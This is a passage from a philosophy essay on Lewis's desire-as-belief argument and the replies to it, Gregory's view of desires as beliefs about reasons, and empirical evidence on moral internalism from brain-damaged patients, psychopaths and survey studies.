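4. By step 2 that value is the same as before, and before she learned A it was equal to C(Å).
5. So C(Å) = C(Å|A).

Step 5 means that A and Å are independent. Learning that Meane got the job doesn't change how probable the voter thinks it is that Meane's getting it would be good. This may be true at a given moment, but it has to stay true whatever she learns.

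Suppose the voter gives A and Å a credence of 0.5 each and regards them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a credence of 0.25. A colleague who has seen the result of the vote and the referees' letters then tells her that at least one of them is true, meaning that either Meane has the job or it would be good if Meane got it.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
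| A and Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Å but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence in Å has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But C(Å|A) is still 1/2, because the colleague excluded none of the possibilities where Meane gets the job. A and Å are no longer independent, so the thesis fails. Her desire also stays at 1/2, because the relative likelihoods of the ways Meane could get the job haven't changed. Her belief that hiring Meane would be good is now stronger than her desire for it to happen.

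Other information can widen the gap. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, consider someone who learns that A and Å are *not both* true. In the example, C(Å) would fall to 1/3 and C(Å|A) to 0. If the voter instead learned only that "Å but not A" is false, C(Å) would fall to 1/3 while C(Å|A) stayed at 1/2. This would reverse the gap, since she would want Meane hired more strongly than she believed it would be good. Hájek and Pettit point out that replacing the equation with approximate equality or mere proportionality therefore doesn't help.

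### What the proof would rule out

If the proof works, a rational person who updates by conditionalisation cannot keep her desires matched to her credences in a fixed set of propositions about what is good, except in trivial cases. Graham Oddie called this a massive problem for realism about value. Hájek and Pettit disagree, because realists need not accept that desires match such credences.

The proof leaves open whether beliefs can *cause* desires. The donor's belief that she ought to give could make her want to give without the strength of her desire matching her confidence. The proof is therefore compatible with Nagel's view and with Smith's practicality requirement, which in its original form is met as long as she has some desire to give.

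The thesis may not be anti-Humean. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, read it as a claim about what rationality requires, and they quote Smith's 1987 remark that Humeans can accept that certain beliefs rationally require certain desires. They add that a subjectivist might accept a version that says a rational person wants things to the degree that she believes they will satisfy her considered desires. Lewis's proof would refute this version as well.

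### Price's conditional version

Huw Price proposed in 1989 that the anti-Humean should equate V(A) with C(Å|A) instead of C(Å). How much the voter wants Meane hired would then match her credence that this is good, *given* that it happens. In the example, both numbers stay at 1/2 when her colleague speaks. Learning that A is true can't make them differ either, because C(Å|A) already supposes that A is true.

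Lewis answered in 1996 that Price's thesis is really a different view. To see why, take a possibility so detailed that it settles every question, including whether it would be good. Given that such a possibility obtains, the credence that it is good must be either 1 or 0, so on Price's formula its value is also 1 or 0. Let G be the proposition that one of the possibilities with value 1 obtains. The averaging rule then gives:

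V(A) = C(G|A)

If G is the same for everyone, all rational people ultimately want G to be true and differ only in their beliefs about what would make it true. Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity and described it as anti-Humean but "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

As Campbell (2017) observes in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis did not try to refute the view that every rational person must have a standing desire for the good. That is a large concession to anyone who thinks, as Smith does, that fully rational people would all want the same things. But this view gives moral beliefs a more modest role than most anti-Humeans want, because the standing desire moves people and their beliefs tell them how to satisfy it. The desire is much like the externalist's desire to do right as such, except that every rational person must have it.

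### How good would it be?

Even if Lewis's proof fails, the original thesis has a simpler problem. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and are about to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so C(Å) is close to 1. You want both saved about twice as much as you want only Ann saved. Since the thesis matches desires to credences, your credence that saving both would be good would have to be nearly 2, but no credence can be higher than 1.

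A defender of the thesis might reply that saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving one. On this view, if you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, you would want to save both only about 5 per cent more than you would want to save Ann alone. But someone who had pulled Ann out would still risk a great deal to save Bob.

This is a version of Smith's complaint against non-cognitivists, because Lewis's thesis makes desire follow certainty and ignores importance.

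Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by allowing degrees of goodness. On his view, a rational person wants something as much as she expects it to be good. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then:

V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ|A)

Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that the world would be good to degree 10 if only Ann were saved, and 10 per cent sure that it would be good to degree 0. The expected goodness is 9. If you are also 90 per cent sure that saving both would make the world good to degree 20, and 10 per cent sure that it would be good to degree 0, the expected goodness is 18. You are equally certain in both cases, but you want the second outcome twice as much. Smith's discussion of the doctor with three drugs has the same form, because the doctor weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

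Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this formula. Humeans hold that people's desires ultimately determine what makes a world good, and anti-Humeans deny this. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the formula follows from the averaging rule once we can sort possible worlds by how good they are. The formula is therefore a safe principle, but we can't use it to decide whether the donor's new desire came from her belief.

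### Goodness that depends on the believer

In the worked example, Å is the same proposition before and after the colleague speaks, but Hájek and Pettit suggest that it need not be. If "good" is indexical, like "here", what it refers to can depend on the state of the person using it. Å may then be a different proposition once her credences and values change, and the probability of that new proposition might match her new desire.

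Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. For almost any desire, one can find some proposition whose probability happens to match the desire's strength, but the match is no reason to call it the proposition that the desired thing is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that some ethical theories make goodness or rightness relative to the believer for independent reasons. A simple subjectivist holds that "It is good that Meane was hired" means "I approve of Meane's being hired". On this view, however, if the voter says that the hiring is good and her colleague denies it, they don't contradict each other, because each is only reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. That would give them a reason to talk, but it seems to give up much of what made Objectivity attractive.

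Their suggestion about rightness is better. Many philosophers think the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results *given her own credences*. This would explain why the doctor who can't tell which drug is the cure ought to give the safer third drug. On this view, what is right for her to do changes as she learns more, but what is good does not. An anti-Humean who adopts this account can match desires to beliefs about rightness without being a subjectivist about value.

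Campbell thinks Lewis made a mistake earlier in the argument. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, the voter's credence in Å must always equal C(H|A). This credence is conditional on A, so learning A can't change it, and A and Å must remain independent. He concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating them as two separate propositions.

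This does not seem to rescue the thesis. If Å is a fixed proposition with a credence of 1/2, learning "A or Å" raises that credence to 2/3 in the example, whatever Å is about. C(H|A) does not change, because every possibility in which A is true remains open. Campbell may therefore have found another reason why no fixed proposition can do what the thesis requires of Å. He acknowledges that Lewis could appeal to his own earlier results about conditionals, which purport to show that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability. Although Campbell replies that this would be a different and controversial argument, it would still be an argument against the thesis.

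Campbell also reads Lewis as letting Å differ between people, whereas Hájek and Pettit read him as keeping it the same for everyone. The example works on either reading because it needs only one voter whose Å stays the same while she learns.

### Facts and values kept apart

Bradley and List question whether learning must ever disturb the independence of A and Å. They describe a possible world as a pair of a complete set of non-evaluative facts and a complete set of evaluative ones. If the probability of each pair is the product of its members' probabilities, learning non-evaluative facts alone never changes a person's beliefs about what is good. The voter can learn who was hired, how the vote went and what Meane did next without disturbing the match between desire and belief. Learning "A or Å" does break the match, because that proposition mixes the two kinds of fact.

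This shows that the thesis is consistent if the objects of desire and the things people learn are all factual matters. That restriction is a significant limitation, however, because facts often bear on values. If the donor admires her aunt's judgement, learning that her aunt gives to famine relief will make her more confident that giving is good. Bradley and List accept that such correlations occur, but think it is then no surprise if learning that something is true changes how much one wants it. The second step of Lewis's proof would then be false.

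### Do people want what they already have?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject that step. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. A proposition that must be true, such as "either the village has food or it does not", is no news, so its value stays fixed at a neutral point, usually 0.

Suppose the donor is half sure that the village has food. She values its having food at 10 and its not having food at −10, which average to 0. The charity then reports that the lorries have probably got through, and her credence rises to 0.9. If the two values still differ by 20, they must now be 2 and −18, because (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × −18) = 0. She would only mildly welcome confirmation but would find a denial dreadful. Once she is certain that the village has food, she values its having food at 0. Bradley and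 Stefánsson compare this with Socrates' claim in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have.

Lewis had defended the step by considering completely detailed possibilities. In his example, pain is the only good thing and we are all about to suffer everlasting agony. Lewis says he has to value this possibility highly, though he gives it negligible credence, because what is good is part of its description. His actual opinions about what is good therefore can't affect its value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to specify its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are further facts about whether it would be good *for rain to be good*.

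They are probably right about news value. But the donor still cares whether the village has food after she learns that it does, and Smith's account of desire allows her to want what she already has. Lewis's step is more plausible if V measures how much she cares. Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) also finds a commitment to this step in influential books by Jeffrey and by James Joyce.

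If V measures news value, the original thesis has a problem even apart from Lewis's argument. The donor's desire falls to 0 when she learns that the food has arrived, but she is as sure as ever that its arrival is good. For the two to match, her beliefs about goodness have to shift in the same way as her desire. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this. On their account, the *ordering* of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed, but the numbers are relative to what the person already takes for granted, so "good to degree 10" covers different worlds as she learns. With that change, they show that a version of the thesis with many degrees of goodness is consistent with decision theory.

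Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's result and offered the anti-Humean three replies. The first is to adopt causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely an act is to bring them about rather than by what the act is evidence for. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the case of Ann and Bob refutes the causal version of the simple thesis too. The second reply is that the result applies only to impossibly idealised agents, and the third is that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism at all. Either of the last two would protect an anti-Humean such as McDowell, who never claimed that desires match credences.

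### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Desire as Belief* (2021), Alex Gregory revives the idea that desires are beliefs, but changes what the beliefs are about. In a post introducing the book, also titled *Desire as Belief*, Gregory (2022) says that to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about. A review of the book in *Mind* traces the idea to Aristotle and the Stoics.

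His main argument starts from a tension between two attractive claims:

1. Only desires motivate people.
2. People's beliefs about what they ought to do, or have reason to do, sometimes explain their actions.

Both claims can be true if beliefs of this kind are desires. Gregory sees a similar tension about rationality, because whether an act is rational seems to depend both on what the agent wants and on what she thinks she ought to do. If her desires are beliefs about reasons, she has only one standard to meet.

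On this view, when the donor came to believe she had a reason to give, she thereby came to want to. Her belief and desire are not distinct existences, so the contradiction in the moral problem disappears. But the solution still assumes that anyone who thinks she ought to give also thinks she has a reason to, and Foot's callous man thinks he ought to give without thinking he has a reason to.

Smith can accept both of Gregory's claims and reject his conclusion, because on Smith's account the donor's belief explains her payment by producing a separate desire. Gregory's account is simpler because it needs no step from the belief to the desire, but it has to fit every desire, not just the donor's.

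Lewis's proof threatens the account only if the strength of a desire is the agent's confidence that she has a reason. A strong desire is better understood as a belief in a weighty reason, but people are often unsure how weighty a reason is. The guest who is half sure that eating lamb is gravely wrong, and half sure that it is harmless, may have a moderate desire to avoid the stew, though she doesn't believe there is a moderate reason to avoid it. Her desire seems to reflect several credences at once, as in Broome's formula, and it isn't clear which single belief it could be.

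Another objection is that people do things they see reason to do while denying that they want to. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* explains some of these denials. A man who says he doesn't want to go to work may mean only that he gets no pleasure from it, and he would admit, if pressed, that he wants to go in order to pay his rent. The same may be true of the donor if she says she didn't want to give but thought she ought to. But Humeans can use this explanation too, since they also need to find a desire behind her payment.

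### Cravings, depression and dogs

Some desires survive the judgement that there is no reason to satisfy them. A man who has given up smoking may be convinced that he has no reason to smoke and still badly want a cigarette. *Alex Gregory's "Desire as Belief"* (Gregory 2021) quotes a page of the book suggesting that beliefs can persist in the same way. Someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals while an old belief to the contrary still affects how he acts. The craving could similarly be a stubborn belief that there is a reason to smoke.

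In McCormack's *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (2023), the rival view is that a desire is more like a perception, in which something *appears* valuable. An oar half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and she doesn't contradict herself. The smoker's cigarette might still look attractive in the same way. McCormack argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that his view implies that people are systematically mistaken in treating desires and beliefs differently. This objection is telling, because we think a man with a lingering belief in women's inferiority is irrational, but we usually think of a lingering craving as a nuisance.

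On both views, a desire can misrepresent how things are. Allan Hazlett's 2024 book on the epistemology of desire contains a similar idea. Gregory (2026), reviewing it in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, reports that one of the book's main aims is to show that desires have accuracy conditions. If Hazlett is right, the Humean contrast between beliefs, which can be mistaken, and desires, which cannot, is too simple. But this wouldn't show that desires are beliefs, since the bent look of the oar is also inaccurate and isn't a belief.

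Depression raises the opposite problem. The depressed donor still believes that she has a reason to give, so on Gregory's view she still wants to. He can say that her desire has stopped moving her, and Swartzer's point that depression also blocks ordinary desires gives this some support. This reply is less convincing if she also feels no relief when a friend makes the payment for her and has no interest in whether it arrives. On Sinhababu's account, very little about her would then count as a desire to give.

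Dogs and babies are the hardest cases. A dog at the back door wants to go out, but it probably does not believe that it has a normative reason to. A defender of the view could credit the dog with a primitive belief that going out is called for, one that requires neither words nor a general concept of a reason. But such a belief might amount to no more than being drawn to the door, which a Humean would call a desire. The defender could instead say that animals' desires are a different kind of state from the donor's. He would then need another account of hunger and thirst, which people share with dogs, unless he treats these as sensations that people take as reasons to eat and drink. This reasonably describes a man deciding when to have lunch, but not a newborn baby crying for milk.

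## Can people judge sincerely and remain unmoved? Evidence from patients, psychopaths and ordinary speakers

If desires are beliefs about reasons, as Gregory holds, nobody can believe that she has a reason to give without desiring to give. Unconditional internalists make a similar claim about moral judgement. In principle, a single person could refute them by sincerely judging that she ought to do something, and understanding the moral words she used, while having no motivation at all to do it. Philosophers used to rely on imagined cases of such a person, known as an amoralist. More recently they have looked for real examples among neurological patients and prisoners, and have asked members of the public whether an amoralist is possible.

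The lack of motivation is the hardest part to check, because even a faint inclination would satisfy internalism, and a person's conduct can't rule one out.

### Can an observation refute a claim about concepts?

One real case of someone making a moral judgement and remaining unmoved would refute the internalist claim that this is impossible. Many internalists think the claim follows from the concept of a moral judgement, and may therefore think observation is irrelevant, but a real case would refute it all the same. Such a case is hard to recognise, however. If an internalist hears of a patient who calls stealing wrong and doesn't care, she can reply that he isn't making a moral judgement, and no brain scan will settle whether he is. Observation helps only if both sides accept some other sign that he is making one, such as his reasoning from the judgement, defending it, and applying it to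 new cases as other people do.

Evidence for internalism faces a further problem, because moral judgement could move everyone psychologists ever tested and still be only contingently connected to motivation. Prinz avoids this problem by treating internalism as a psychological thesis about what human moral judgements are made of. Sinhababu restricts the Humean theory of motivation in a similar way. With these restrictions, observations can support the theories as well as count against them, but the theories no longer apply to other possible agents.

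### Patients with frontal brain damage

In 1975 surgeons removed a brain tumour from a successful, happily married professional man known in the medical literature as EVR. He lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VM cortex), which lies behind the forehead and above the eyes. Afterwards his intelligence was intact, but his business ventures bankrupted him and he was divorced twice. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied EVR and similar patients, whose condition Damasio called "acquired sociopathy".

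Roskies (2003), in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?*, argued that these patients are real counterexamples to internalism. They seem to know what is right. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) notes that they typically score high on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning. In the best-known item, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and testers grade the reasons people give for their answers. Yet the patients often fail to act as they say one should. Most people also sweat slightly when they see a disturbing picture, which electrodes detect as a change in skin conductance, but VM patients do not. Roskies takes the missing response as evidence that they have no motivation.

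That inference is doubtful. Skin conductance measures arousal, and a woman can fill in her tax return because she thinks she ought to without any rise in arousal. In the experiment that Damasio and two colleagues reported in 1990, the patients did not react to emotionally charged pictures when they only looked at them, but did react when they had to comment on them. Commenting is closer to judging than looking is, so this result hardly suggests that the patients' judgements leave them unmoved.

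The evidence about conduct and reasoning is limited too. EVR's troubles look more like imprudence than wickedness, and some researchers think that VM patients have a general deficit that sometimes shows up in moral situations, rather than a specifically moral one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who suffer the damage early in life can become violent, whereas people who suffer it as adults do not. Perhaps moral judgements still motivate the adults to some degree, or perhaps the adults behave peaceably out of habit. As for reasoning, the 1991 study of preserved social knowledge that Roskies cites examined only one patient. She acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had yet run the best-designed tests. Such a test would have to find a patient judging that he himself ought to do something now, and then check whether he had any inclination to do it.

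### Is internalism either trivial or false?

Roskies presents her argument as a dilemma. If internalists claim that moral judgement motivates everyone who makes it, their view is substantive, but the patients are counterexamples. If they restrict the claim to practically rational people, as Smith does, they must explain what practical rationality is. If being practically rational just means wanting to act as one judges best, the restricted claim is true by definition. It also isn't specific to morality, since it applies equally to a judgement about the best way to drive to work.

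Roskies's charge of triviality is not quite fair to Smith. Critics have disputed his argument from coherence at length, which they could hardly do if it were only a definition. He also wouldn't mind that his account covers non-moral judgements, because he thinks moral judgements motivate people by being about reasons. The charge is more damaging to internalists who appeal to "normal" people without saying what makes a person normal.

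### Do the patients have moral beliefs?

The other half of the dilemma depends on how one describes the patients. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggested that VM patients may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or may be motivated after all. EVR had used the word "wrong" competently for decades before his surgery, so it is hard to believe that he then forgot what it means. The most promising suggestion seems to be that the patients are somewhat motivated, because the evidence against it is so indirect.

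In 2010 Philip Gerrans and Kennett argued that moral judgement requires agency, in particular the ability to think of oneself as having a past and a future. To feel bound by a promise, I have to see myself as the person who made it and who would have to live with breaking it. VM patients are poor at this, so on Gerrans and Kennett's view they don't make genuine moral judgements. Their account fits EVR's imprudence well, but it sets a high standard for judgement, because a man who can't plan his week can apparently still think that his neighbour was wrong to hit a child.

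An internalist could also suggest that VM patients are less motivated because they form weaker judgements than other people about what they ought to do. Internalism allows for this, since it does not imply that every judgement moves people equally. To test the suggestion, researchers would need to measure the strength of a patient's judgement independently of how much it moved the patient.

Michael Cholbi accepted that the patients reason normally and understand moral concepts, but denied that they have moral beliefs. He suggested that they might be reasoning hypothetically, much as an atheist can work out what follows from a doctrine of the Trinity. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that hypothetical reasoning would not be enough. A patient may accept that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them, but he needs an opinion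 about slavery to answer "Is it wrong to sell people?" as others do.

Cholbi could say that the patient merely supposes that slavery is wrong. He would then have to explain what happened to the belief the patient held before his injury, and how a supposition with the same content replaced it. Nothing else about the damage suggests that it destroys old beliefs.

Cholbi also appeals to behaviour. People who believe something typically act in certain ways, and the patients do not act as people with moral beliefs typically do. Roskies objects that Cholbi assumes internalism, the view in dispute, if he means that anyone who believes an act is right *must* be moved to do it. If he means only that such people are *usually* moved, the patients may be exceptions.

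His most unusual argument is that VM patients are bad at telling what other people believe, and so may be wrong about their own beliefs. Roskies replies that the patients pass the ordinary tests of understanding that someone else holds a false belief, although they have trouble with stories about a faux pas, where one has to see that a remark will hurt somebody. Knowing one's own belief also doesn't depend on being able to attribute the same belief to others. Fermat presumably knew that he believed his last theorem when he had no grounds for thinking that anyone else did.

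These replies are persuasive, but Roskies's own explanation of the patients goes further. She proposes that people need VM cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. On her account, damage to it cuts the path by which moral thinking normally triggers emotion and motivation. This would explain why children with early damage have trouble learning moral concepts while EVR kept his. She compares him to people with hippocampal damage, who cannot form new memories of facts but still remember who they are. Because the path from belief to motivation is causal, she concludes that the connection between them is contingent.

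A non-cognitivist can reply that if a moral judgement is a desire-like attitude, the damage may leave only the belief-like part of what used to be a moral judgement. The dispute would then be about which part of the patients' psychology to call the judgement, not about how that psychology works. Roskies has the stronger case as long as the surviving state does everything else that a moral judgement does.

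In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial (VM) prefrontal cortex. The patients answered most questions as other people did, but they were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several in cases that most people find agonising. This is some evidence against Roskies's claim that such patients judge normally. It does not show that they fail to make moral judgements, because an answer that a utilitarian might give is still a moral judgement.

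### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Unlike EVR, psychopaths have been callous for as long as anyone has known them. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared their condition to colour-blindness. If they are blind to morality, they don't make moral judgements and so are not counterexamples to internalism. If they know that their acts are wrong and don't care, they may be the amoralists whom externalists describe.

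For years the main evidence that psychopaths are morally blind came from psychologist Robert Blair's (1995) study of how people distinguish moral from conventional rules. Children as young as three can tell them apart. They say that talking without raising one's hand would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair concluded that psychopaths are significantly more likely to miss the distinction.

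Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, explains how little evidence supports this conclusion. Blair tested ten psychopaths, all white men held in a treatment facility, and only six failed the task. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but instead they treated conventions as if no authority could set them aside. Men who hope for release have a motive to sound strict about rules, and pathological lying is one of the signs clinicians use to identify psychopaths.

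Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) designed a version of the task in which calling every act wrong doesn't help. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were ones people consider wrong even if no rule forbids them, and asked the prisoners to pick these out. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although some components of the score did, and so did intelligence.

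Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) instead gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups thought it less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than to cause a similar harm at a distance, even when both would save more lives, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. Sackris counts this among the failures to replicate Blair's result, but the task was different, so the study is better described as independent evidence that psychopaths make ordinary moral distinctions.

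Later reviews reach similar conclusions. According to Sackris, a review of 25 years of research by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2020) found psychopaths about as capable of moral judgement as controls. A meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found only weak correlations between psychopathy and unusual moral responses. There are exceptions, such as a 2016 study by Samantha Fede and colleagues in which psychopaths were more likely than others to classify words for wrong acts as "not wrong". But a few unusual verdicts do not show that someone lacks the concept of wrongness.

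Sackris's explanation starts from research on healthy people, which has not found any part of the brain devoted to moral judgement. He infers that nobody could lose the capacity for moral judgement while the rest of his judgement stayed intact. This does not follow, since a man with no sense of smell may judge perfume badly without having lost a "perfume faculty". Sackris replies that the emotions psychopaths are supposed to lack also guide ordinary choices, such as those about food and clothes, so a general lack of feeling should affect those choices too.

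So internalists can no longer assume that psychopaths lack moral concepts, but the later studies don't give externalists the counterexample they want. In "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care", Cima and her colleagues tested only the knowledge. The evidence that psychopaths don't care came from the diagnosis and the criminal records, and internalism allows that a man could commit terrible crimes while feeling a faint reluctance that doesn't stop him. The feature of the sorting task that kept prisoners from exaggerating also made it possible to do well without sincerely judging anything, because a prisoner could rely on knowing which acts *other people* consider wrong. Hare called this the "inverted commas" use of moral words.

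### What ordinary speakers are willing to say

If the dispute is over what counts as a moral judgement, it makes sense to ask the people who use the term. Shaun Nichols (2002) told a group of students about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who feels nothing when he hurts people and has killed for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but that he doesn't care. Nearly 85 per cent of the students said that he really understands that hurting others is morally wrong.

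Nichols also described Bill, a mathematician who likewise feels nothing about hurting people but never does it, because he thinks it is irrational. Most of the students denied that Bill really understands that hurting people is wrong. This is odd if they were thinking about motivation, because Bill refrains from hurting people and John does not. They may have thought that Bill refrains for the wrong kind of reason, or taken John at his word.

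When Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues (2015) tried to repeat the study, they got quite different results, and they suspected that the word "understand" had affected people's answers. A barrister can understand that her client did wrong by the standards of his church without believing that he did wrong. In their surveys, people were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understood* that an act was wrong than that he *believed* it. They concluded that most people probably have some internalist conception of moral belief.

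Two of those researchers, Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund, had reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2013 study. They described a woman who watches a television programme about a famine and isn't at all motivated to give money. Most people said she could still think that she is morally required to give, and Strandberg and Björklund found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of internalism. They asked whether such a woman is *possible*, which is closer to what philosophers disagree about than whether a particular man believes something. But it is also easier to say yes to, since people will grant that almost anything could happen.

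Derek Leben and Kristine Wilckens (2015) found in three experiments that internalist intuitions are not widespread, and that participants' answers depended partly on how they themselves evaluated the situation in which the agent made the judgement. The second finding should worry both internalists and externalists, because if disapproving of what an agent does makes a participant less willing to credit him with a sincere moral opinion, her answer may express criticism of him rather than her grasp of the concept of moral judgement.

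Prinz uses a study in which participants considered two marijuana smokers. One feels no guilt and doesn't mind when others smoke it, but says he thinks it is morally wrong. The other feels guilty and feels negatively about others who smoke it, but says it isn't wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a majority thought that the first smoker doesn't really believe it is wrong and that the second does. Prinz concludes that ordinary people treat emotions as both necessary and sufficient for a moral attitude. But the second smoker's guilt doesn't stop him smoking, and the story doesn't mention any inclination to stop, so the answers link moral opinion to guilt more directly than to motivation.

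The surveys suggest that people use "thinks it's wrong" in a stricter and a looser way, and that a question can bring out either. If so, there may be no single answer to whether John believes that hurting people is wrong, and Suikkanen's suggestion about vagueness seems right for this sort of case. An internalist who claims to report a truth about the shared concept has to say that at least a large minority misuse it, and an externalist who calls amoralists obviously conceivable has to say the same about the people who think the first smoker is fooling himself.

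### Are emotions part of moral judgement?

Prinz's main argument for internalism, which does not rely on what people say about smokers, is that moral judgements consist of emotional attitudes and that emotional attitudes motivate. A good deal of research supports the second premise, although some emotions, such as mild wistfulness about the past, seem to motivate very little. Prinz relies on several findings to support the first.

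1. Brain scans indicate that people are in emotional states when they make moral judgements.
2. Changing people's emotions changes their judgements. Disgust makes them condemn wrongs more harshly, anger increases condemnation without affecting praise, and happiness increases praise without affecting condemnation.
3. People with unusual emotions have unusual moral views. People with Huntington's disease feel less disgust and can show deviant sexual behaviour, while psychopaths, who lack other negative emotions, are insensitive to crimes against persons.

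The common objection is that emotions may accompany moral judgements without being part of them. Morality concerns things that matter a great deal to people, so it would be surprising if they felt nothing while thinking about it. Mood can also influence a judgement without being part of it. A gloomy mood may make a person think her train is more likely to be late, but that doesn't show that gloom is part of her belief. Prinz needs evidence that a judgement disappears when the emotion does, and only his third finding is of that kind.

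That finding is weak for psychopaths. If the reviews are right, psychopaths have reduced emotions but fairly ordinary moral judgements, roughly the opposite of what Prinz predicts. The evidence about disgust has weakened as well. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, has only a very small effect on moral judgement, and they suspected that even this might be due to journals favouring positive results.

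Prinz also argues that people sometimes act morally when it isn't in their interest, and that the simplest explanation is that moral judgements motivate by themselves. Externalists can explain such behaviour just as simply, because most people grow up in communities that teach them to care about others and about doing right. Externalists also accept that moral judgement *usually* comes with emotion and motivation, and brain-imaging studies, mood experiments and acts of self-sacrifice all fit that claim.

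### Normal people, past judgements and communities

Many internalists have responded to cases like EVR's by loosening the necessary connection. James Dreier proposed in 1990 that it holds only for psychologically normal people, so EVR, the psychopaths and the depressed donor are not counterexamples. This proposal depends on what "normal" means. If being moved by one's moral judgements is part of being normal, Dreier's claim is trivial in the way that Roskies described. If "normal" means "like most people", whether someone's indifference counts against internalism depends on how many others share it. For example, if a virus damaged everyone else's VM cortex, EVR would become normal without any change in his state of mind.

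An appeal to normality does not cover every case either, because the aid worker who stops after twenty years, while still judging that she ought to help, may be normal. Internalists can accommodate her with what Björklund, Björnsson and others call "deferred internalism". On this view, someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or makes that judgement against a background of connected moral judgements that come with motivation. The aid worker's past judgements provide that background, and EVR's judgements from before his operation presumably do the same for him.

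A lifelong psychopath may have no such past. Jon Tresan therefore considers a communal version, in which an individual's belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in his community. A psychopath can then have moral beliefs because his neighbours care about what they call wrong. This has some plausibility, since money works in a similar way. A man with no interest in spending a five-pound note can still own one, but only if people have at some time exchanged such notes for something.

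These views explain the patients and psychopaths as well as externalism does, which raises the question of what internalists have kept. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, helps to answer this by explaining Tresan's distinction between two claims. The first is that if the donor judges that she ought to give, that very state of mind cannot exist in her without motivation. The second is that, necessarily, a state *counts as a moral judgement* only if motivation accompanies it, whatever the motivation comes from. Strandberg's comparison with widows illustrates the second claim, which is about when to apply a label. Tresan points out that this second kind of internalism is compatible with almost any version of cognitivism.

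That compatibility makes internalism less useful as a premise. The motivation argument for non-cognitivism requires that the donor could not make her judgement without being motivated. A communal internalist accepts that she could, provided that her neighbours were motivated, and so has no reason to deny that her judgement is a belief. For the same reason, the claims that make up the moral problem no longer contradict one another. An externalist could also agree with the communal internalist about every actual patient, prisoner and survey respondent.

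Communal internalists and externalists would still disagree about some imaginary cases. Suppose that the people of a remote island learn a moral vocabulary from visitors. They apply it to new cases as reliably as the visitors did and argue carefully about whether their fishing customs are unjust, but none of this has ever moved any of them. A communal internalist has to say that the islanders have no moral beliefs, whereas an externalist can say that they have many and don't act on them. This disagreement is real, but it is no longer about how moral judgement works in the donor. It is also unclear why the islanders would bother to argue. If they do so because they care about the result, the example no longer describes people who are unmoved.

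### Moral intuitions and moral beliefs

Kauppinen thinks internalists are right about moral intuitions and externalists about moral beliefs. An intuition, in his sense, is how things seem to someone, which can differ from what they believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, killing one healthy person for organs that would save five can seem wrong to a convinced utilitarian, even though he believes it would be right.

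Kauppinen argues that moral appearances, unlike visual ones, move people. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but he can't do it. Kauppinen thinks this is because turning Jim in doesn't *seem* right to Huck, and this appearance motivates him independently of his belief. Kauppinen takes such intuitions to consist of emotions like anger and guilt, felt from a point of view that any reasonable person could share.

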